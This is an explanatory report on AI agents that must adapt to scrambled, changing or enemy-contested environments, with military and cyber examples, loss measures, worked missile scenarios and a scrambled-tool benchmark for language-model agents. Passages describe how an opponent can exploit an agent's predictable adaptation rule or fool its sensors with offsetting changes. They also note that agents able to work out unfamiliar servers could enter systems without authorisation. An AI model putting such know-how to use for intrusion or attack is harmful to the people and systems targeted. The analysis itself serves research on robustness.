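# Agents That Adapt to Unfamiliar and Hostile Environments: Their Relevance to Military and Cyber Operations

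## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings, acts on them, observes the result and acts again, often over many steps. Engineers usually develop agents in simulators or on recorded data, and many perform much worse when conditions differ from those they learned in. Machine-learning researchers study this problem under the names "generalisation" and "transfer". Armed forces are interested in it because they expect to use AI where conditions change without warning and an opponent causes some of the changes.

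Much of the public record comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the US Department of Defense. In 2019 it launched SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme on agents that cope with unexpected changes to their world. CASTLE (Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments) followed in 2022, to train agents that defend computer networks. A year later DARPA (2023) invited proposals for TIAMAT (Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies), which aims to move robots and vehicles from simulation to the real world within a day.

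The reasoning behind these programmes comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Military and cyber operations take place in unpredictable settings, and opponents contest them.
2. An agent that fails outside its training conditions is of little use in such settings.
3. An agent that transfers, meaning that it keeps useful performance in environments it did not train in, removes that obstacle.
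4. So transfer makes an agent relevant to military and cyber operations.

A reader can accept most of this argument and still doubt its conclusion, because two of its terms are broad. "Relevant" can mean anything from "worth researching" to "fit to rely on in battle", and "unpredictable" can describe both a storm and an enemy.

### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example | Military or cyber example |
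|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | An AI system that observes an environment, acts in it and observes the results, over many steps | A robot vacuum cleaner | A program that watches a network and disconnects infected computers |
| Policy | The rule, usually learned, by which an agent picks its next action from what it has observed | "Slow down when the car ahead brakes" | "Cut off any computer that starts probing its neighbours" |
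| Transfer | Keeping useful performance in an environment the agent did not train in | A self-driving car that learned on motorways also copes with city streets | An underwater vehicle that learned in a simulator also navigates the open sea |
| Distribution shift | A difference between training conditions and conditions of use, whatever the cause | A medical tool developed on tidy research data receives noisy hospital data | A drone moves from a dense city to a coast |
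| Scrambled environment | A familiar environment whose names, controls, layout or rules somebody has shuffled | A kitchen where someone has swapped the contents of the drawers | A server whose commands carry random labels |
| Dynamic environment | An environment that keeps changing while the agent acts in it | A house fire spreading in a high wind | A network whose administrators install updates while they investigate a break-in |
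| Contested environment | An environment in which an opponent tries to blind, mislead, disconnect or destroy the agent | Email, where spammers reword messages to get past the filter | Airspace where an enemy jams a drone's radio link |

A policy is usually written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a when the environment is in state s. Without retraining, a policy that uses only the current state gives the same probabilities every time that state recurs, even if the last attempt failed. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) notes that a policy can also use the whole history of states, actions and rewards so far. An agent with such a policy can adapt while its learned parameters stay fixed, because unexpected results become part of the history and change what it does next.

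Forms of transfer differ in how much preparation the agent gets. Kirk and colleagues use "zero-shot" only when the agent gets no training in the test environments and no data from them. TIAMAT allows more preparation. *From Abstraction to Reality* (Noorani, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which teams get an hour to explore an unfamiliar simulated environment before the scored run and, in a later phase, eight hours of practice on real terrain. Claims that an agent "transfers" should therefore include how much preparation it had.

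Transfer is often measured by the generalisation gap, which is the average error in the test conditions minus the average error in training. A small gap is not enough to show that a system transfers well, because, as Kirk and colleagues note, a system performing at random in both has a gap of zero. The definition in the table therefore requires *useful* performance.

Scrambling is the least familiar of these ideas outside the field. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated computer system in which an ordinary command such as read_file has a meaningless label such as fn_x9. The labels on the command's inputs and outputs and the words for success and failure are also random. An agent has to work out what each command does by running it and looking at the results. The researchers can reassign some of the labels between tasks to imitate a software update,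 which makes the environment dynamic as well as scrambled. It is not contested, because nobody in it is trying to make the agent fail.

Defence officials use "contested" in a narrower sense when they talk about radio. In an article from Joint Base San Antonio, Texas, one US official described a contested environment as one where adversaries have become smarter at jamming and can deny US forces a frequency that the adversaries are not using themselves.

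This literature defines "novelty" in two ways. DARPA's solicitation *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019) defines it as a situation that violates an implicit or explicit assumption about agents, the environment or their interactions. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) counts any element of the environment that was absent from training, which makes almost everything outdoors novel, including the shape of each cloud. This report uses DARPA's narrower definition, which picks out the changes that should worry a commander.

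### The military case for adaptable agents

Few soldiers would dispute the first premise. *MCDP 1 Warfighting*, the U.S. Marine Corps' basic doctrine manual, includes "Uncertainty", "Fluidity" and "Disorder" among its headings on the nature of war.

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest statement of the whole argument from inside a military organisation. Most of its authors work at US Navy research centres. The paper argues that a rich environment is likely to present challenges that neither the training data nor the engineers accounted for, and that in war the opponent changes the environment as well. Robustness to novelty "will be required, before AI has the role envisioned within mission critical environments". DARPA sponsored the work, but a disclaimer separates the authors' views from official policy. The requirement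 is therefore the judgement of naval researchers who work on the problem, not one that the Navy has adopted.

Chadwick and colleagues take their historical example from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia. Serbian troops were more steadfast and better equipped than the allies had expected. Their surface-to-air missiles and anti-aircraft guns forced allied aircraft to fly higher than planned, which made targets harder to find. The troops also used missiles with radar emission control, which the allies had not foreseen. The example supports the first premise well but the second much less, because people did the adapting on both sides. To illustrate a machine's failure, the paper uses a simulated air strike in which an agent does not register that the enemy's missiles have gained range.

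SAIL-ON's stated motive is broader. According to DARPA's solicitation, novel situations are typical of military operations, and acting appropriately in them is "a key characteristic needed for potential military applications of AI". The launch announcement, DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), lists an adversary's surprise actions, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain as conditions that troops face. Ted Senator, the programme manager, asked readers to imagine the rules of chess changing mid-game, so that rooks moved like bishops or the aim became to capture all the pawns. An AI system would have to recognise that the world had changed, work out how, adapt its response and update its model of the world. DARPA says existing systems keep applying outdated techniques until someone retrains them.

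Why not just retrain them, then? DARPA's answers to this are, to my reader's likely surprise, mostly practical.

Self-driving cars improved because companies collected data from tens of millions of miles of driving, including rare events, on roads with known rules. Senator thought it impractical to collect similar data for military vehicles that travel off-road in hostile country, let alone for systems in the air or at sea. Simulation is the obvious substitute, but DARPA's *Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies* estimates that training in highly realistic simulators takes months or even years for some military platforms. Noorani and colleagues contrast that with the Air Force's 24-hour planning window. A more realistic simulator would not solve the problem either, since DARPA considers it often impossible to model an adversary precisely.

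This is the best support for the second premise, because it explains why the usual repair comes too late. However, it comes from a funder arguing for its own programmes, and it describes a problem without showing that anyone can solve it.

*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) discusses planning software for an underwater robot. Its simulator assumed that every change in the sensor readings reflected a meaningful change in the world, but in the open sea readings fluctuate all the time. A system built on that assumption keeps reporting discrepancies and making new plans, and the robot can freeze, drift off course and lose contact with its operators. In effect, the robot could carry out only trivial tasks. It operated successfully after engineers, rather than the agent itself, added logic that grouped the readings into ranges so that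 the planner no longer reacted to noise.

Networks change for more ordinary reasons than battlefields do. DARPA's *CASTLE* describes new vulnerabilities appearing daily while attackers look for new paths to critical systems. Advanced defences watch for subtle changes in a network, but they lose accuracy as the network continually changes for legitimate reasons. A defender's own maintenance therefore causes distribution shift. Tejas Patel, who managed the programme when DARPA (2022) announced it, also said that attackers often understand a network's vulnerabilities better than its defenders do. HSToday, a homeland-security news site, reported that CASTLE would train its defensive agents in "open, evolving, and adversarial environments".

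### Three readings of "relevant"

In the weakest sense, transfer is relevant if a military funder wants it, and the grants show that some do. Two researchers at the University of Central Florida received $1.2 million under TIAMAT for work on robust transfer learning. The University of Virginia's *RAMPART* project has $2.15 million from CASTLE to study network defence until August 2027. A grant is evidence that an agency would value an ability, but agencies often fund abilities because nobody has them yet. DARPA classed SAIL-ON as "6.1", the Pentagon's budget code for basic research, and wanted its products to be available to AI researchers at large. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page now lists the programme as complete.

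A more demanding reading is that an agent is usable in one bounded task. In one test that Noorani and colleagues propose for TIAMAT, for example, a robot receives a description of a disaster scene and must search for survivors, then report the location of every injured person in a blue shirt. Transfer matters here because no two disaster scenes look alike. Operators can also make an agent usable by narrowing the task or controlling the setting, as the owners of warehouse robots do, but DARPA complains that military users can seldom control their setting.

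The most demanding reading is that people can depend on the agent against an enemy. Chadwick and colleagues mean something like this when they write about mission-critical environments, but the argument is weakest on this reading.

Transfer may well be necessary for that kind of dependability. If an agent fails whenever conditions depart from its training, an opponent can defeat it by changing something, without understanding it in any depth. But plenty of systems are useful in war without any ability to transfer. A sea mine that explodes on contact has no learned policy. The Serbian guns and missiles of 1999 did not adapt, but they pushed NATO's aircraft to higher altitudes because their crews chose where and when to use them. When a person supervises a system closely enough to notice a change and respond, the person supplies the adaptability. The second premise is therefore too strong.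 It applies only to agents that must act without timely human correction or whose operators cannot repair them as quickly as conditions change.

Transfer is not sufficient either, so the third premise removes one obstacle but leaves others. An agent's abilities transfer only to a particular range of environments, and Kirk and colleagues doubt that anyone can improve generalisation in every setting at once, because better performance in some settings could mean worse performance in others. In a contested environment, the opponent partly determines the setting. An agent might fly well over every city and coastline in its tests and still fail against an enemy who searches for the one condition it handles badly.

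The research literature has the same division. Kirk and colleagues exclude generalisation to new opponents and teammates from their survey. They grant that one could treat another player mathematically as part of the environment, but researchers who work on that problem tend to use quite different methods, designed for variation that comes from other players. A good score on the benchmarks in their survey is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would perform against an enemy.

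### The same ability in civilian use

This ability has both civilian and military uses. A robot that can cross unfamiliar rubble to reach a survivor, for example, can also cross it on a military mission. USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020), an article from one of the universities in SAIL-ON, reports that the Defense Department hopes for applications ranging from autonomous disaster-relief robots to self-driving military vehicles. Noorani and colleagues explain the aim of TIAMAT with the example of a firefighter who changes tactics when high winds spread a blaze.

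The overlap is even closer in computing. The tasks in ScrambleToolBench mix system administration and diagnosis with cybersecurity, and all of them use the same set of 28 tools. An agent that can work out how an undocumented server behaves after an update would save a maintenance team a good deal of time, but it could also work out a server that its user has no right to enter. DARPA wants CASTLE's planned open-source software to help defenders anticipate which weaknesses an attacker may exploit, and a list of those weaknesses would be useful to attackers too. The University of Virginia project's description of the threat covers both military and civilian infrastructure.

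## How random change differs from an opponent who adapts

Storms and enemies require different tests of an agent. A storm's path does not depend on how the agent flies, but an enemy can watch the agent, learn what it does badly and create more situations that expose those weaknesses. DARPA also distinguishes natural shift from input that an adversary controls.

### Three measures of failure

Here π stands for the agent's policy and c for the conditions it meets, such as the weather, the terrain and the enemy's equipment. The loss ℓ(π, c) measures how badly the policy does in those conditions. In the examples below it is 1 for a failed mission and 0 for a successful one, so the average loss is the chance of failure.

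*Expected loss* is the average over one new distribution of conditions, Q:

E[ℓ(π, c)], where c comes from Q

Testers estimate it by running the agent many times in a new place and averaging the results.

*Worst-case loss* is the highest expected loss over a set U, which contains every distribution that the designer wants to allow for:

max over Q in U of E[ℓ(π, c)], where c comes from Q

*Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes training against this measure as a game. One player picks the model's parameters to reduce the loss, while the other looks for the distribution in the set that makes the loss highest.

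*Opponent loss* is the loss when somebody chooses the conditions after studying the policy:

max over b in B of E[ℓ(π, c)], where the plan b determines c

Here b is a rule for choosing conditions based on everything the opponent has seen, including the agent's earlier actions, and B is the set of such rules that the opponent can carry out. If the opponent can only pick one distribution from U and keep it fixed, opponent loss equals worst-case loss. The two losses differ when the opponent can react to the agent or do something the designer did not include in U.

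An agent can have a low expected loss and a very high opponent loss, because rare failures barely change an average. Suppose an agent fails in one condition out of 1,000 and succeeds in the others. Its expected loss is 0.1% if all the conditions are equally likely, but its opponent loss is 100% if an opponent can produce the bad condition at will. Ordinary testing may also miss the problem, because 300 random trials have about a 74% chance of never including that condition. An opponent with a copy of the agent, or enough recordings of it, does not have to rely on random trials to find it.

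The difference can be very large for image classifiers. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) compares the probability that random noise changes a classifier's answer with the size of the smallest deliberate change to the image that does so. Most networks tolerate a great deal of random noise, yet for virtually any image an attacker can find a change that flips the answer and is too small for people to notice.

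Both can be true because an image with 150,000 pixel values can change in 150,000 independent directions, and only a few of these lead quickly to an image that the network labels differently. Random noise spreads across all the directions, so very little of it goes in those few. If the boundary between two labels were flat, a random change would have to be nearly 400 times (√150,000) as large as a well-aimed one to cross it. These results concern single images, and agents act over many steps, so the numbers do not apply directly to agents, which are better tested in experiments with trained opponents.

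### A worked example: Scenario Zero

Scenario Zero, the simulated air strike in the Navy researchers' paper, is simple enough to work through by hand. An AI agent controls a fighter jet that must destroy an enemy ammunition store while evading two surface-to-air missile launchers. The agent succeeds as long as the missiles' range stays constant. When the range increases, the agent does not detect the change and keeps sending aircraft, which the missiles shoot down before they reach the target.

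Chadwick and colleagues propose modelling the new missile range as a normal distribution with three levels of difficulty. The means are 50, 55 and 60 km, and the standard deviations are 2, 2.5 and 3 km. Their early tests used single fixed values, and they planned to use the distributions next.

The agent can now choose between two routes past one launcher. The near route passes 56 km from it and the far route 66 km, but the far route carries a 10% chance of running out of fuel. The routes and the fuel risk are invented, as are the frequencies of the three cases (98%, 1% and 1%) and the assumption that a jet within range is always lost.

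| | Near route fails | Far route fails |
|---|---|---|
| Easy case: range 50 km, standard deviation 2 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Medium case: 55 km, standard deviation 2.5 | 34% | 10% |
| Hard case: 60 km, standard deviation 3 | 91% | 12% |
| Cases occur 98%, 1% and 1% of the time | 1.4% | 10% |
| Enemy picks the case | 91% | 12% |

In the easy case, 56 km is three standard deviations above the mean, so a missile reaches the near route only about once in 740 attempts. In the hard case, 56 km is below the mean and most missiles reach it. The average chance that a missile reaches the near route is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 34% + 0.01 × 91%, or about 1.4%. The total risk on the far route is about 12%, almost all of it from fuel, because even in the hard case a missile reaches 66 km only 2.3% of the time.

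The near route is about seven times safer in expected loss, but if the enemy picks the case, the far route is safer by about the same factor. An agent trained on the 98-1-1 mixture would fly the near route, and its record would look excellent until its habit gave the enemy a reason to bring better missiles. The 1% is how often the hard case came up before anyone was flying at 56 km, and an enemy who notices the route can raise that frequency.

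An enemy's options are limited. If the enemy's best missile belongs to the medium case, the near route fails 34% of the time, not 91%. Opponent loss therefore depends on what the opponent owns and knows, so estimating it requires intelligence officers as much as engineers.

Putting every imaginable threat into the set U would also be a mistake. Singh and colleagues warn that too large a set makes a model pessimistic, so it does worse in the conditions it actually meets. In Scenario Zero, for example, Chadwick and colleagues score a successful mission as 1, an aborted one as 0.5 and a failed one as 0. If U includes an invented missile that always reaches 80 km, both routes always fail in the worst case. The agent then gets its best guaranteed score, 0.5, by aborting every mission, even though the near route would succeed more than 98% of the time in the original mixture.

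Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, express this trade-off as a bound. Their set contains every distribution within a distance r of the training data, and they ask how much extra loss the system suffers in the place where people actually use it:

extra loss ≤ sensitivity to the shift + cost of caution + a remainder that does not depend on r

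As r grows, the set comes closer to covering the real conditions, so the sensitivity falls, but caution reduces performance more. Choosing r well requires some idea of how far conditions will move. Li and colleagues note that without this information, reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible.

Military planners would often know the direction of a change but not its size. They might expect enemy missiles to gain range without knowing how much. Li and colleagues find that an alternative called "robust satisficing" can do better when people badly underestimate the size of such a change. It sets an acceptable loss for ordinary conditions and limits how fast the loss can grow as conditions move away from them. However, they tested it on stock-ordering problems, where customers do not usually change their demand to hurt the seller.

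### When the encounter repeats

So far we have assumed that the enemy picks a case only once. In a real campaign, both sides see what happened and try again, so the agent also has a chance to learn.

Suppose an agent starts out believing in the 98-1-1 mixture, flies the near route and loses the jet to a missile. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the hard case rises from 1% to (0.01 × 91%) / 1.4%, or about 66%. The medium case is then at about 25% and the easy case at about 10%. If the case stays the same and each missile's range is drawn anew, the near route has about a 68% chance of failing on the next mission, compared with 11% for the far route, so a single loss is enough to make the agent switch.

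*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) develops this idea in general form. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent that cannot see everything relevant to its decisions. Here, the agent keeps a joint belief about the state of the world and which shift has occurred, so it can plan without being told what changed. The paper proves that the value of a plan remains a piecewise linear and convex function of that belief, a property that an established family of planning methods needs.

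However, the missile calculation holds only if the case stays the same. Chadwick and colleagues list other changes that Scenario Zero could include, such as launchers that become mobile, decoy launchers, and a compromised sensor that sends the jet false data. Launchers could also stop guarding the ammunition store and start hunting the jet. An enemy with these options can react to how the agent responds.

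A second invented example shows how this affects an adaptable agent. Each day, before a jet takes off, the enemy places its one mobile launcher in either the north or the south corridor. The launcher always brings down a jet in its own corridor. The table gives the share of jets lost over a long campaign under three rules for choosing the jet's corridor.

| Agent's rule | Launcher never moves | Worst fixed odds | Enemy has learned the rule |
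|---|---|---|---|
| Always fly north | 0% or 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Change corridor after each loss | Close to 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Toss a coin each day | 50% | 50% | 50% |

"Fixed odds" means the launcher is in the north with the same probability q every day, whatever the agent does. An agent that switches corridors after each loss spends a fraction 1 − q of its days in the north, where it loses with probability q, and a fraction q in the south, where it loses with probability 1 − q. Its total loss rate is 2q(1 − q), which is at most 50%.

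Changing corridor after a loss is the only adaptive rule of the three. It works almost perfectly against a launcher that stays put, and does as well as a coin toss against the worst fixed odds. But an enemy who has worked out the rule destroys a jet every day, because after each loss he knows which corridor the next jet will use. Choosing by coin toss never brings the loss rate below 50%, but the enemy can't raise it by studying how the corridors are chosen.

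The ability to adapt, which the whole argument for transfer relies on, can therefore be a weakness against an opponent that reacts. The adaptive rule and the coin toss have the same worst-case loss over fixed distributions, so only a test with such an opponent can distinguish them.

An agent can also do better over repeated encounters than in a single worst case, because the enemy starts out ignorant and has to spend time, and perhaps launchers, finding its weakness. He may be able to move a launcher overnight but need years to field a longer-range missile. Engineers can change the agent's policy in the meantime, which makes what he has learned out of date. But a patient enemy can lose a few early rounds on purpose and save the surprise for an important mission. The outcome depends partly on which side learns faster, which neither expected loss nor worst-case loss measures.

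The test software that Chadwick and colleagues describe runs "campaigns" of successive battles and introduces a novelty, such as a longer missile range, after a certain number of them. This is a reasonable way to test whether an agent learns from its losses, but it cannot measure opponent loss because the novelty arrives on a schedule, regardless of what the agent has been doing.

### Five places where a change can enter

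Missile range and launcher position are only two of the things that can change. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort changes by the part of the agent's interaction with its environment that they alter. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. At each step the world is in a state s, the agent receives an observation o and takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r. The probability of the whole step is a product of five parts:

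p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) × p(o|s) × p(a|s, o) × p(s′|s, a) × p(r|s, a, s′)

Each part can change while the others stay the same. Most of the examples in the last column are adapted from the changes that Chadwick and colleagues list.

| Source of the shift | What changes | Possible example in Scenario Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The situation at the start | The launchers stand in different places |
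| Observation | How the same situation looks to the agent | A compromised sensor shows a launcher where there is none |
| Policy implementation | How software and hardware turn the policy into actions | Engineers compress the policy to fit a smaller onboard computer |
| Dynamics | What follows from an action | Flying at 56 km now gets the jet shot down |
| Reward | What counts as success | Commanders add a no-fire zone |

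Wibowo and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness covers only the sources of change that somebody tested. Their reanalysis of published scores from a benchmark of simulated robot-hand tasks supports this. Under severe changes of colour and texture, which they class as a change of initial state, a method called PIE-G lost about 30% of its original success rate and another called SGQN lost 64%. When the camera moved, which is a change of observation, PIE-G lost 81% and SGQN lost 43%. A buyer who tested only colours would have chosen the method that lost more of its success rate when the camera moved. The percentages are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read the original success rates off published graphs.

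They then ran their own experiment, in which three standard learning algorithms had to cross a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles to reach a goal. After 250 practice runs they changed one of the five parts, and the agents kept learning for another 150. When the obstacles began to move, DQN recovered to a success rate of 91%, while PPO ended at 40%. When the agents' view of the grid shifted by one cell in each direction, PPO did better, ending at 90% compared with 61% for DQN.

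PPO had reached only 73% before the changes, compared with 96% for DQN, so part of its later success may come from ordinary learning it hadn't yet finished. Each condition also had only five runs, and the results varied widely between them. The experiment is good evidence that the source of a change matters, but it is of little help in choosing an algorithm.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, supports the same conclusion. It tested 17 algorithms designed for robustness under 273 combinations of disturbances. The robust algorithms beat standard ones on average, but both groups got markedly worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of shift an algorithm was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well. This is more worrying than a failure to generalise from one source to another, because it means that a method can't be relied on even for the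 kind of shift it was designed to handle.

An agent that will face an opponent needs more than testing against a wider range of changes. The taxonomy classifies a change by what changed, not who caused it, and an enemy may be able to cause several of the changes in the table. If an agent handles four sources of change perfectly and the fifth badly, its average across the five can still look respectable, but the enemy will use the fifth.

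Changes can also hide each other. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left side of a room 70% of the time, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera image is mirrored. The agent still sees "left" 70% of the time, so it can't detect either change from these observations alone. Once it moves, it can detect the change because its movements look mirrored. The example involves no enemy, but someone trying to deceive an agent would have good reason to make two changes that cancel out in its sensors.

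### What robust behaviour implies about an agent's knowledge

We learn little about how an agent handles other sources of change by testing it on one, so it would help to know what an agent needs in order to cope with all of them. Richens and Everitt (2024), of Google DeepMind, prove mathematically in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that does well across a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

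A causal model is a diagram of which variables affect which, together with the probabilities that connect them. Unlike correlations alone, it predicts what will happen when somebody intervenes. For example, a pilot may notice that radar signals and missile launches occur together, but needs a causal model to know whether jamming the radar would stop the missiles.

"Doing well" in the theorem means low regret. Regret is the difference between the average result of the best possible policy for some conditions and the average result of the agent's policy in the same conditions:

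δ = E[U] under the best policy − E[U] under the agent's policy

Here U is utility, the score the agent tries to maximise. Regret is a fairer measure than raw loss because it is zero for a mission that no agent could have completed.

The shifts in the theorem are "local interventions" and random mixtures of them. A local intervention takes one variable and replaces its value by a rule that looks at nothing else, such as "set the range to 60 km" or "add 10 km to the range". If the agent's regret stays at or below δ for all of these shifts, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model. Every probability P′ in the reconstruction is close to the true probability P:

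|P′ − P| ≤ γ(δ), where γ(0) = 0

For small δ, the permitted error γ grows in proportion to δ. With zero regret the reconstruction is exact.

The two routes in Scenario Zero show the main step of the proof. An experimenter tells the agent that the hard case will occur with probability q, and the easy case otherwise, and asks which route it would take. An agent with zero regret takes the near route when q is small and switches when q reaches about 11%, where both routes fail equally often. If the experimenter already knows three of the four failure probabilities, they can calculate the fourth from the switching point. Richens and Everitt's algorithm looks for such switching points across many mixtures and recovers the whole model from them, including relations between variables that the agent cannot observe. An agent that switched at 50% would have a wrong model of the missiles and would lose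 more jets as a result.

"Learned a causal model" therefore means that somebody could extract the model from the agent's choices across all the shifts. It doesn't mean that engineers would find a diagram inside the neural network. Richens and Everitt also tried the extraction on simulated data from 1,000 small random environments, each with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden variables. These environments are far simpler than a battlefield, but the result's strength comes from the proof, so the proof's assumptions deserve more attention than the simulation.

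The theorem assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. This assumption does not weaken the main claim, because adapting to an unknown shift is harder than adapting to a known one and requires at least the same knowledge.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a low-regret policy for a given shift. Having to be given the shift is a serious limitation in war, where nobody announces it. With a perfect causal model, the agent in Scenario Zero could have worked out what to do about a 60 km missile, but it would still have had to infer from its losses that the enemy had one, as the Bayesian agent did.

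The set of shifts is also too large for any finite series of tests to cover, because it includes every local intervention on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still have learned some causal knowledge, but that its model would be less complete. A good score on a benchmark with a dozen variations therefore does not prove that an agent understands its surroundings.

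The assumption that matters most for opponents is that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. The choice between the near and far routes satisfies this assumption because a missile's range is the same whichever way the jet flies, but a launcher that moves to meet the jet violates it. Richens and Everitt believe they could drop the assumption, since it mainly simplifies the proofs. Judging by its title, a later paper cited in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* extends the result in this direction.

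Even that extension would not automatically cover an enemy who adapts. A local intervention follows a rule that ignores every other variable, whereas an enemy who sends his launcher wherever the jet is going is responding to the agent's choice. Richens and Everitt also point out that many methods for discovering causes assume independent mechanisms, meaning that one part of the system can change without altering how the others work. They note that this is equivalent to assuming that the process contains no agents. An enemy can break this assumption, because a longer missile range may also change where he parks his launchers.

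The theorem implies that, except in rare, finely balanced environments, an agent's regret must exceed δ for at least one shift in the set if a good causal model cannot be recovered from its choices. An enemy who can find that shift and bring it about can make the agent do worse than it needed to. But a good causal model does not guarantee protection against an enemy. An agent could have an exact model of missiles, fuel and distance and still change corridor after every loss, and the enemy in the two-corridor example needs to know only that pattern.

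## Experiments in scrambled and changing environments

Researchers don't need an opponent to test whether an agent can learn unfamiliar rules. They build an environment that the agent cannot know in advance, change parts of it at random or on a schedule, and count how often the agent still succeeds. This estimates the agent's expected loss under those changes, but not its loss against an opponent.

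Most agents in recent experiments are large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, connected to software that lets them act. LLMs learn from vast amounts of text, which makes their adaptability hard to measure. If an LLM uses a command called read_file correctly, it may have worked out what the command does, or it may be relying on the thousands of programming manuals it was trained on. Scrambling the command names rules out the second explanation.

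### Tools without names

ScrambleToolBench, which Toh and colleagues released in August 2026, is the most direct test of this kind. The agent starts with no description of its 28 tools, whose names have been replaced with meaningless ones. The tools do jobs such as listing files and checking network connections. If the agent calls a tool with the wrong inputs, an error message lists the expected inputs, also under meaningless names, and the agent can try again. Only three commands keep their ordinary names, because the agent needs them to submit an answer, skip a task or stop.

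The tasks come from 20 templates, including some for security work. The software fills in new file names, ports and users each time, so an agent can't memorise the answers. In one example, the agent has to find a passcode. It guesses that one label reads files, gets an error, tries another label and finds a clue that points to a stored setting. It looks up the setting with a third tool and submits the passcode. The next task starts immediately with the same tools, so what the agent has learned should save it work.

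Toh and colleagues ran 15 models through 20 episodes of five tasks each, with at most 100 steps per task. An episode counts as complete only if the agent solves all five tasks. After a control run with ordinary names and a run with scrambled ones, they added three complications, first separately and then together:

- Drift: between tasks, seven of the 28 labels move to different tools, as they might after a software update.
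- Random failures: 15% of valid calls return a timeout message instead of a result.
- Time limits: in some tasks a certain command starts a countdown, and the agent must finish within ten steps or the system resets.

| Share of episodes completed | Mean of 15 models | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scrambled names | 32% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
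| Scrambled, with drift | 23% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Scrambled, with random failures | 26% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Scrambled, with time limits | 19% | 70% | 80% | 65% |
| Scrambled, with all three | 3% | 0% | 20% | 25% |

Few models scored close to the average. With scrambled names alone, three models completed every episode, nine completed 10% or fewer, and the other three completed between 45% and 60%. The 3% in the bottom row comes entirely from Google's two Gemini models. The other 13 never completed an episode with all three complications.

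Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode under drift or random failures alone, but none when all three complications were combined. The all-or-nothing score exaggerates this drop, because Sonnet 5 still solved 57% of the individual tasks in the combined condition, compared with 81% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With only 20 episodes per condition, the difference between Sonnet 5's zero completed episodes and Gemini 3.1 Pro's four could be due to chance.

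Toh and colleagues point out that when a tool doesn't do what the agent expects, the agent has to decide whether the tool has failed temporarily or moved permanently. This helps explain why the complications are so much worse in combination. GPT-5.4 eventually retried 59% of timed-out calls when random failures were the only complication, but only 44% with all three. Sonnet 5 had the opposite problem. It retried timed-out calls even more often in the combined condition and made 5.3 calls per task to labels that no longer did what they used to, compared with 2.3 under drift alone. Almost all its failures came from running out of steps.

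A run by Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows how this happens. The model had learned that one label searched for files. After a drift, the label returned empty lists, and the model took this to mean it had the file name wrong. It tried one search pattern after another in a seven-step loop instead of checking whether the label had moved.

Mistakes like this only use up the agents' steps. The 28 tools just look things up, so a wrong call can't delete a file or shut down a server, and timeouts don't count towards the limit. On a real network, an intruder who tries one tool after another gives the defenders more chances to notice, and a defensive agent that does the same may disconnect a machine that people need. The patient search that helps a model do well here may therefore be too risky on a live system.

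### The shortcut the agents missed

The best models relied on patient search, although a much more efficient method, which Toh and colleagues call cycle tracing, was available. It would also work in the kitchen with the swapped drawers. If you open the cutlery drawer and find tea towels, you next try the drawer where the tea towels used to be, since something else must be in it now. If that drawer holds spices, you try the old spice drawer. As long as you remember where everything was, you can continue this way until you find the cutlery.

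The same thing works for labels. In this small example, the drift has moved three of them:

| Label | Before the drift | After the drift |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reads a file | Lists the users |
| B | Checks a connection | Reads a file |
| C | Lists the users | Checks a connection |

An agent calls A to read a file but gets a list of users. C used to list users, so the agent calls C, which now checks a connection. B used to check connections, so the agent calls B, which reads the file. Because of the drift, the agent has made three calls instead of one.

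Each drift in ScrambleToolBench moves seven labels in a single loop of this kind, so tracing takes at most six extra calls. Trying the other labels at random would take about 14 calls on average, which is more than the ten-step countdown allows unless the agent searches before the countdown starts.

Toh and colleagues also work out what tracing would cost per task. A task needs four tools, and the chance that a drift has moved at least one of them is

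1 − C(21, 4) / C(28, 4) ≈ 71%

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tools from n. Multiplying by six calls gives an average of about 4.25 extra calls per task.

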